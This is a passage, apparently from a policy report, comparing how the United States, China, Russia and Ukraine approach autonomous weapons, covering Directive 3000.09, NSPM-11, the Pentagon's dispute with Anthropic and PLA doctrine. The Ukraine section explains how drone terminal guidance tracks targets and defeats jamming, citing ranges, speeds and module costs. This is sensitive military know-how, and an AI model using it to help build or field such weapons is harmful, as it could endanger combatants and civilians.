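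The last row describes the most dangerous case because it can apply to both sides at once. Each side then has a reason to attack and knows that the other does too. Autonomous weapons would create this situation if a surprise attack could destroy most of the enemy's drones in their depots or disable the few control centres that direct them. A force can reduce the danger by dispersing its drones and enabling them to operate without any one headquarters. The enemy then gains less by striking first, and the force risks less by waiting.

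The stakes are highest where nuclear weapons are also vulnerable. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, define strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Horowitz, interviewed on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), discusses the risk that "machine-speed" conflict poses to this stability, particularly for states that cannot be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack. Such a state might fear that a swarm of conventional drones was coming to destroy its nuclear missiles, and launch them first.

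Leaders may act as if fielding autonomy first gives an advantage when it does not. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that decision-makers could rush AI into use because they assume early deployment will be decisive, and that such choices may be hard to reverse. Believing the comparison with nuclear weapons gives a general a reason to cut trials short and a rival a reason to attack before the software is ready.

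## How far the United States has moved toward speed

The United States has moved much further toward speed in its budgets, organisation and instructions than in its rules on autonomous weapons. The administration requested about 240 times as much money for its autonomous warfare group in 2027 as it received in 2026, and the Pentagon is planning a new command. But in early December 2026, three months after the president's deadline for a new version of Directive 3000.09, the 2023 version still appeared to be in force.

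In July 2026, Tan knew of no reports that American forces had deployed offensive weapons that choose their own targets, although the Pentagon had not directly denied deploying them. This restraint is partly a choice. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. The armed forces could probably make such a drone autonomous by changing its software and their own orders, so they could start using such weapons quickly if the rules loosened.

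### Replicator and its successors

The push for speed began before Hegseth. In August 2023, seven months after the Pentagon revised the directive, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to counter China. That November, Bajak (2023) warned in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* of immense technological and personnel challenges.

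Replicator struggled to meet its targets. According to Defense One (2026), it was "limping along" by 2025 without steady funding or a permanent home, and Congress complained that progress had stalled. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a series of test failures in September 2025, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). A reliable public count of deliveries is hard to find. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

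The group received $225.9 million for 2026. The administration then asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request would cover all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase presumably replaces money that the services would have requested themselves.

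Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs budget assessments for the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that most of the money would pay for rapid development. "It's not that you're buying one set baseline," he said, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Spending it this way makes sense if countermeasures quickly make any one model of drone obsolete.

The group may never receive most of this money. The administration put the $53.6 billion in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and only $1 billion in the ordinary budget. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by September the bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass, and that one general feared the group would lose momentum. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion in its own spending bill, which would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget but less than 2% of the request.

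Hegseth has also reorganised the work twice since June. He first created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities". Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

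The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent obtained the planning memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The memo gives the Pentagon until 7 January to nominate a commander. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

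The target date is more than two years after Replicator's deadline, and the command will be the fourth body since 2023 assigned to get drones to the forces faster. Each reorganisation takes time, but a command could give the work the permanent organisation that Replicator lacked. The planners also want the services to create career fields for robotics. If they do, the career fields may matter more than the money, because people who spend their careers on drones are more likely to learn how to fight with them.

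### What the January strategy changed

In January, Hegseth demanded monthly figures for deployment speed. These figures give the leaders of his seven "pace-setting projects" a reason to release a system before they understand its faults, unless someone measures its failures just as often.

Hegseth's new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it. But the directive has its own procedure for waiving the senior review, which only the deputy secretary can use, and Hegseth's strategy leaves open which procedure would prevail.

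### A close reading of NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is more balanced than Hegseth's strategy. In it, signed on 5 June, President Trump tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available without delay. But he also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he demands rigorous testing, which Hegseth had listed among the blockers. He gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, and wants a test range for national security AI if Congress funds it.

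Trump's definitions are demanding. A robust system must keep performing even "outside intended operating conditions", which is where critics expect autonomous weapons to fail. A controllable system must be one that people can monitor and correct. Nobody can do either with a munition that has lost its radio link, so a strict reading would rule out autonomy in the conditions where it is most useful. The Pentagon could answer that a commander controls such a weapon through the limits set before launch. Trump does not say which reading he intends, or how reliable a system must be.

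The passage on accountability says commanders remain responsible for "these obligations", but these concern only censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Elsewhere Trump praises the chain of command and criticises competitors for their "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he never requires human judgement over the use of force. That requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which he ordered Hegseth to update.

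Trump also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance. The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December, no revised text or explanation for the delay had appeared in public. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so he could not lawfully keep even an unpublished revision from them. Trump also wants the directive reviewed every year.

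A week after Trump gave the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, who led work on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, though he also wanted Congress to write the central role of human judgement into law (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

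A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and its current version already allows weapons to attack without human approval. Anyone who believes the official could therefore mistake a new version that allows such attacks for a radical change.

A small change in wording could have larger effects. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If each tank still belongs to the "specific target group" that the operator chose, the drones are semi-autonomous and can avoid the senior review. If not, they are selecting new targets and are autonomous. The current text is unclear on this point. A new version that defined the group broadly would let many more weapons avoid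 the review, while leaving the review in place.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It later asked them to permit all lawful uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

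On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A federal court in California issued an injunction in its favour on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service interprets the second ruling as undoing the first.

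The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the immediate question was who should decide when such models are ready. The government has a good argument that a company should not be able to switch off software that soldiers depend on in battle. Bondar and Mande of CSIS similarly want the military to own its orchestration software, to protect it from the decisions of chief executives. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to prevent any company from disabling or restricting such systems, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy.

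But Amodei's objection was about reliability, which the directive's tests are supposed to establish. Once suppliers agree to any lawful use, the Pentagon's own testing becomes the main protection against putting an unreliable model in a weapon. Punishing Anthropic may make that testing harder, because other companies now have less reason to volunteer what they know about their models' weaknesses.

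### Test offices and the limits in law

The offices responsible for testing and oversight are short of people and money. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the working council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The meetings stopped before Trump returned to office, so his administration did not cause all of the neglect.

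The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration then proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The formal testing requirements remain the same, but fewer people will be available to design demanding trials or challenge a favourable result.

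Most of the safeguards also depend on officials who want to move faster.

| Safeguard | Source | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over the use of force | Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary, who must notify Congress of changes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need |
| Reliable and controllable military AI | NSPM-11 | The president |
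| Companies' limits on how their models are used | Contracts | Hegseth's strategy demands contracts without them |
| Yearly report to Congress on autonomous weapons, until 2029 | Statute | Congress |

The laws Congress has passed so far mostly require the Pentagon to report what it does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. The notice must come within 30 days, give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. This makes it harder to waive the review quietly, but the Pentagon needs nobody's permission to issue a waiver, and it may put the details in a classified annex.

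The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review process and the requirement for human judgement into law. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and record how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill would.

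The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and calls for a separate robotics command. Even so, parts of its draft may be stricter than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody can supervise after launch. It is unclear whether a Harpy-like munition would comply if its control link worked only when nobody was jamming it. NOTUS also points out that the draft does not explain what human judgement would involve. The draft describes the controls a weapon must have, but not how long or how carefully a person must consider an attack.

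The Senate committee would make the operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work, which would be difficult if Congress also accepted the proposed cut. The House committee would leave more to the Pentagon, asking it to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's text.

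### What had been slowing the Pentagon down

Procurement and organisation appear to have delayed American autonomous weapons far more than the senior review has. No weapon is known to have entered that review before 2023. Its effect since then is harder to judge, because officials have repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons they are reviewing.

Replicator's main known problems were its funding, its lack of a permanent home and its test failures. Skipping the failed tests would have avoided delays but given soldiers drones that did not work. Bondar and Mande blame the way the Pentagon organises such efforts, starting with a grand concept at the top and then spending years pushing it down to the units. They contrast this with Ukraine, which built its software from soldiers' requests.

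Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the review cannot explain the slow approvals that Vincent describes. Hegseth also blamed procurement when he announced the new command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Oliverio reports.

Some checks, such as the repeated software approvals that Courtney criticises, cause delay without adding much safety. The Barrier Removal Board could save time by making the services accept the same evidence. Cutting the operational test office would save little time, because it neither buys weapons nor clears software for military networks.

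## What China's armed forces plan, fear and field

Many Americans believe that China puts autonomy first. In a Brookings Institution paper, Kania (2020) warned that the Chinese military could rush to deploy "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" weapons, although she was encouraged that its scientists were starting to debate safety.

The belief is about half right. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, orders AI prototypes in large numbers and often wants them within months. But Chinese experts distrust poorly tested machines, and the Communist Party is reluctant to let officers act without orders. Public evidence does not show how many of the PLA's new machines choose their own targets.

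### Intelligentized warfare and systems confrontation

Chinese officials divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization connects them through sensors and data networks. The third phase, intelligentization, adds AI, and the PLA calls a form of war built around AI "intelligentized warfare". Stokes told a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) that Beijing considers these phases necessary to keep pace with changes in the technology of war.

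In a 2017 speech to the party's congress, President Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, and the five-year plan of 2021 repeated the order. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the PLA had still not published guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Bresnick thinks the PLA keeps its definition of intelligentization vague on purpose. Descriptions of China's doctrine therefore rely heavily on what Chinese officers, engineers and academics write in journals and newspapers.

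Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, found that those writers imagine a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. The writers Bresnick studied predict that drone swarms will attack in coordination, that software will find targets and assess damage faster, and that fewer and fewer people will be on the battlefield. These predictions leave open who would order the attacks, since a general could command such a battle from a bunker.

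The enthusiasm for AI follows from a theory about modern war. A modern force often finds a target with one machine, sends its position over a network to a headquarters, and attacks it with another machine, so the weapons lose much of their value if the network fails. Chinese strategists therefore expect future wars to be "systems confrontations", in which each side tries to disable the network that connects the other's forces. Their method for winning is "system destruction warfare", which means striking sensors, communications and command posts to paralyse everything that depends on them. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the Pentagon considers this likely to be China's "principal theory guiding its way of war". For instance, a Chinese commander facing an American carrier group might gain more by blinding the satellites that find the group's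 targets than by sinking one of its escorts.

AI could help such a commander pick out the critical points in a mass of data and strike them before the enemy moves or repairs them. But the enemy would attack China's network too. Some of the authors Bresnick read conclude, like American advocates of speed, that drones need more autonomy to keep working when jamming cuts their links. Others would rather build networks that are harder to jam.

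The PLA's purchase requests suggest that it wants software for the early steps of targeting first. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 unclassified requests for AI-related products that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests about targeting concerned finding, locating and tracking targets, the first three of the six steps in the American targeting process. Few dealt with later steps such as choosing a weapon and attacking. This would fit a plan to leave the decision to attack to people, but it is weak evidence because the study left out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where software that attacks by itself would be more likely to appear.

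### What Chinese experts worry about

Bresnick searched for Chinese journal articles on AI and weapons from 2020 to 2022, read 130 of them in full, and then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at other universities 12. The remaining 11 came from authors elsewhere or gave no affiliation.

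Many of their worries concern data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data with which to train weapons. Some authors consider exercises a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of combat, and a system trained on them may behave differently in a real war. Others point out that even combat data would be hard to use, because it is difficult to label what a sensor detected in the confusion of battle, when the enemy is trying to deceive. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its data on paper.

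They also complained that the PLA lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons, that trials were expensive, and that no set of trials could cover every situation a weapon might face. Several authors wanted manufacturers to test each component thoroughly before connecting it to others, so a drone would have to pass by itself and then again as part of a swarm.

Without good tests, soldiers have little basis for trusting a machine. Some authors feared that operators would ignore software whose reasoning they could not follow, and others that operators would rely on it too much. Weapons that people could not control might hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war. Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought that new technologies could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely. Yet they generally wanted China to develop these weapons, because they saw them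 as its best chance of defeating a strong opponent.

Most also believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, while officials in Washington feared that China was, so both countries had a reason to hurry.

These articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists know about the problems that worry their American counterparts, but they cannot show how common such doubts are in the PLA. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and left out the 71 that did not. His search terms included "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would favour articles about danger. Engineers who complain about poor testing may also want a larger testing budget. Censorship has the opposite effect, because authors who criticise the PLA risk their careers. Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence policy.

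Some of the doubts are also out of date. Analysts who wrote before 2023 that AI could not reason beyond calculation were describing systems far weaker than today's. But better models do not solve the shortage of combat data or the lack of test standards.

The PLA's purchasing looks bolder than its experts' writing, but its short deadlines for prototypes do not show what it demands before it gives a weapon to a unit. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and gave companies only three to six months to deliver. Hegseth would probably approve of that pace, but a human-centred force can also experiment quickly before it decides what to field, because a failed prototype costs little and harms nobody if it never leaves the laboratory.

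### Party control and delegation

In a PLA unit, a party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Analysts disagree about whether a party that controls its army this closely will welcome or resist autonomous machines.

China's leaders may welcome military AI because they distrust their officers. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that the leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Software that analyses the battle and recommends actions could make up for some of the officers' inexperience. Hill and Gerras similarly argue that rulers who fear their own soldiers may prefer autonomous weapons because they cannot mutiny.

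The same distrust could also make the party refuse to delegate. It puts a commissar beside each commander, so it has reason to be uneasy about a weapon that nobody can supervise once the radio link is lost. Bresnick argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may limit the value even of software that only gives advice. Fast recommendations are of little use if officers must then wait a long time for approval to act on them.

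Chinese officers are discussing this problem in public. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four articles since July in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, on giving frontline commanders more freedom. The first, on 30 July, endorsed mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an aim and let them decide how to reach it. In October, two authors complained that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to ask for permission "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, but insisted that larger operations remain under central command.

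Two air force researchers went further in November, writing that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower". They described how Ukrainian units using Delta can strike targets in their assigned area without asking again if they already have the authority. The article ran on the newspaper's page about foreign armed forces, so it describes Ukrainian practice, not a rule for the PLA. American analysts doubt that the party will let its officers make such decisions.

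Separating decision-support software from autonomous weapons resolves much of the disagreement. Software at a headquarters gives senior leaders more information and lets them direct more of the battle themselves, which should suit a distrustful party. The procurement study includes a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The party is likely to be more cautious about autonomous weapons, because they are most useful where headquarters cannot see or reach them.

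The Ukrainian rule that the air force researchers describe could link delegation to officers with delegation to machines. It grants authority in advance to act within a set area, as a commander does when launching an autonomous weapon. If the party accepted such a rule for its captains, it would find it harder to object to machines, which cannot deliberately exceed their instructions.

### From research to units in the field

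The boldest plans are at the research stage. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous drone swarms for urban warfare, particularly in Taiwan. The article describes an effort to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and allow strikes with minimal human oversight. Buildings block radio signals, so there is a strong case for letting drones act alone in cities, but errors there are also more likely to kill civilians. The research is evidence only of interest in such weapons.

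China has displayed far more autonomous capability than it has proved. At the Victory Day parade in September 2025, it showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. In April 2026 the *New York Times* published *Mutually Automated Destruction*, an article about the race to build autonomous weapons. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a Turkish news site's summary of *Times* reporting, cites three defence and intelligence sources for the assessment that Chinese and Russian work on drones and autonomous systems had overtaken American efforts. According to Harici, the Pentagon completed its view of China's capabilities by analysing the parade, and officials then urged American companies to speed up production.

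A parade shows a machine's size and shape, and perhaps what it can carry, but almost nothing about the software that determines whether it can find a target in bad weather or recognise a decoy. The Pentagon presumably also had secret intelligence, but the public cannot assess it. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics & Peace, puts the United States ahead in autonomy software, citing companies such as Waymo and Tesla. Both judgements could be right if China leads in the number and variety of its machines but trails in what they can do on their own.

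The public evidence from trials is also thin. On 25 March 2026, state television showed the whole operation of Atlas, a swarm system with a vehicle that launches the drones, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The command vehicle suggests that people assign the swarm's tasks, but it does not show whether they approve each attack. CETC, a state electronics company, wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use of swarms, according to Liang's (2026) *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* in the state newspaper Global Times. CETC also cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It would judge a swarm partly by whether it survives, understands its surroundings and plans well. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), an official video from August, shows army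 drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat, but not who or what chose the target.

Contracts are better evidence than requests because a company has agreed to do the work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts to study how the PLA draws on civilian technology. But a contract may still produce a useless product. The *Foreign Affairs* essay goes too far in concluding that the PLA "is delivering", since its main example is swarms that the PLA is still developing. Probasco and colleagues, who include all three of the essay's authors, are more careful in their study, writing that they cannot tell whether the requests led to workable systems.

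China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. The Chinese company DJI is the world's largest maker of civilian drones, and the government offers subsidies and tax incentives to companies that adapt their products for defence. The United States has struggled to buy drones in quantity. According to a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, the Pentagon's drone initiative had ordered 22,320 systems and received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. Ukraine, by comparison, built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. Reliable figures for China's military output are scarce, but its factories would probably let it expand production of small drones faster than the United States could. They would help it much less with stealth aircraft or software.

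The PLA already has some uncrewed systems. In November its air force released new footage of the GJ-11, a stealth drone. A commentator quoted in Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026) put its take-off weight at more than ten tons. The air force is also adding simulated uncrewed wingmen to its fighter pilots' training, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). Training pilots to work with such machines, first in a simulator, is closer to a human-centred doctrine than to an autonomy-first one. But China bought the Harpy from Israel in the 1990s, so for about thirty years it has probably owned a weapon that meets the Pentagon's test for autonomy.

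Even a well-equipped PLA would have little experience of using these machines in combat. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the war the most systematic by any outside power, but notes that China can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting. Russian combat data might help, if Russia shares it and it applies to Chinese machines.

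### The weapons China would ban

China has told other governments that it would accept a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that a ban would barely constrain it. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN expert group, divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable. An unacceptable weapon has five features. It carries a lethal payload, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

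The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that the ban covers only weapons with all five features, so a weapon with four would escape it. No competent army would want a weapon with all five, because it would be as likely to kill the army's own troops as the enemy's.

Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The table applies both tests to the three weapons from the start of this report.

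| China's tests | Patriot in automatic mode | Drone with terminal guidance, link lost | Harpy, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control for the entire task | No | No | Arguably |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No |
| **Unacceptable (all five)** | No | No | No |
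| **People can suspend it at any time** | Yes | No | No |

The drone and the Harpy fall between the two categories. China would not ban them, but on a strict reading they would not be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend a weapon without a working link. Taken literally, this suspension rule is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits weapons that no one can supervise after launch. But China also wants each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so no outside body would enforce the rule.

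The narrow definition is older than this paper. According to Lawfare, an American legal site, China supported a binding agreement in 2016 but left that support out of its April 2018 paper, which described autonomous weapons very narrowly. A few days later its delegation called for a ban. China (2025) again asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but did not mention the five features. This behaviour is consistent with a government that wants to keep its options open while appearing to favour restraint, but also with one that sincerely fears only the most extreme weapons.

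### What outsiders cannot observe

Analysts can count launch vehicles in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the drones inside need a person's approval to attack. That may depend on a software setting or a standing order, and the PLA could change either quickly. Foreign analysts also lack the PLA's trial results and weapon failure rates. An exercise in which drones kept choosing and attacking targets after jamming had cut their links would be strong evidence of autonomy, but the PLA has little reason to publicise such an exercise.

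Even the open evidence is becoming harder to check. Probasco and colleagues studied procurement requests that are no longer online, and withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily verify their interpretation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends studying China's civilian drone companies and research institutes instead. Their data can help outsiders estimate what China can build, but not the conditions under which a Chinese unit would let a machine fire.

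This uncertainty matters for the race between the two countries because a state that doubts that its rival tests thoroughly has a reason to cut its own testing short. China has published nothing about its trials that would settle an American planner's doubts. Chinese commanders may not know how well their new weapons would work in a war either, because their forces last fought one in 1979.

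## What autonomy has achieved in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have the combat experience that China lacks, so their war is the main evidence on whether militaries benefit from fielding autonomy early. It supports fielding one modest kind early, software that completes an attack on a target a person has chosen. There is much less evidence on weapons that choose their own targets, and most of it concerns a single Russian drone.

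### Russia's plans and what replaced them

Official Russian thinking gives AI a supporting role. CNAS (2024) found that Russian planners see it as a way to analyse data and help operators and commanders decide. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals, describes software that would forecast losses or the pace of an advance and suggest courses of action. The commander would still decide and take responsibility. As written, this doctrine is human-centred, but it concerns headquarters software and leaves open whether a munition may choose its own target.

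Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russia relied on ambitious projects run by its defence ministry and large arms companies, and several disappointed. A digital command system for frontline units took part in a 2016 exercise and entered production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and vulnerable to jamming. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes similar trouble at the drone company Kronshtadt, which advertised AI aids for the operators of its Orion drone. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the wrecks found no advanced computers on board. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to lead a swarm of up to ten smaller drones, but it was still in development in 2024.

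More useful weapons came from outside the big companies. Civilian engineers and volunteers worked in garages, in close contact with frontline units, to build the Molniya, an attack drone made of foam and plywood. The government paid for mass production after the drone had proved itself in combat. The first version reportedly cost about $300, while a Lancet, an established Russian loitering munition, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 second-version Molniyas and 400 Lancets.

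Russia's defence ministry took the same approach to personnel. In August 2024 it created the drone unit Rubicon, partly by absorbing successful volunteer units. Rubicon's members both fight and teach. Ukrainian troops soon noticed better Russian coordination and more attacks on the antennas and supply lines that their own drone crews depend on. Rubicon's success comes more from training and organisation than from autonomy, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict.

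This way of working resembles an autonomy-first doctrine because combat takes the place of formal trials. Russia limits the financial risk by paying for large numbers only after a weapon has worked. But soldiers and civilians near the front suffer the consequences of the failures, and some faults come from skipping cheap checks. For example, Russian troops adopted AlpineQuest, a hiking map app, to mark targets and share positions. In early 2025 a version carrying spyware spread among them and sent out their locations and files.

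### How jamming breaks an attack and software completes it

Most of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from a camera on the nose. The commands and video both travel by radio. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains how jamming can stop such an attack. A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the frequency that carries the commands. As the drone approaches, the noise grows stronger and the pilot's signal weaker, until the drone can no longer receive the commands.

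Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 72 km/h needs about 12 seconds to cross 250 metres. A truck driving at 36 km/h covers about 125 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight on will miss it. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and even without jamming the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late.

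Terminal guidance steers a drone to a target its pilot has already selected, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the link between them. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target such as a truck in an enlarged part of the picture, and flips a switch while the drone is still in contact. A small computer on the drone then draws a box around the truck. One program tracks the truck from frame to frame, while another steers the drone towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module of this kind that costs $50 to $100. Another widely used system, VGI-9, adds a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction, so a drone can cross a jammed area before its pilot has found a target.

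The software may follow an object without identifying it. The Molniya's version, for example, tracks a moving object that stands out from its background. If the tracker switches from the vehicle to something beside it, the drone will attack the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

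### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

The best-known estimate of autonomy's value in this war, from CSIS's study of Ukraine, is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It compares drones that a pilot steers all the way with drones that steer themselves after a person has confirmed the target. The estimate therefore measures the value of semi-autonomous weapons, which a human-centred force could also use.

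The estimate comes from interviews in which several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were right. Some of these companies may sell the equipment. CSIS gives no count of launches and hits, and does not say whether the two groups of drones faced similar targets, jamming and weather, or had equally good pilots. Highly skilled pilots typically hit 30–50% of the time without the software, so a difference in skill could explain part of the gap.

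It is also unclear which failures are counted in the success rate. If only 60% of drones got close enough to lock on and 80% of those hit, the success rate for all launches would be 48%. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that units struggled to bring quadcopters with this software within range of a target. He called the technology "raw" and reported problems with moving targets. The term "hit" is also loose, because the software can usually guide a drone to a vehicle or trench, but not reliably to its weakest point.

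CSIS adds to the confusion in its summary by stating that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right if the starting rate is 20%, but if it is 10%, they become seven to eight times more likely to succeed. The figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and both the software and the jammers have changed since.

If the estimate is roughly right, the savings in drones and crew effort are large. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. Multiplying that number by Bondar and Mande's figure of three to six people per mission gives the crew effort in the table, where a person who takes part in five missions is counted five times.

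| Hit rate | Drones per hit | Crew effort per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
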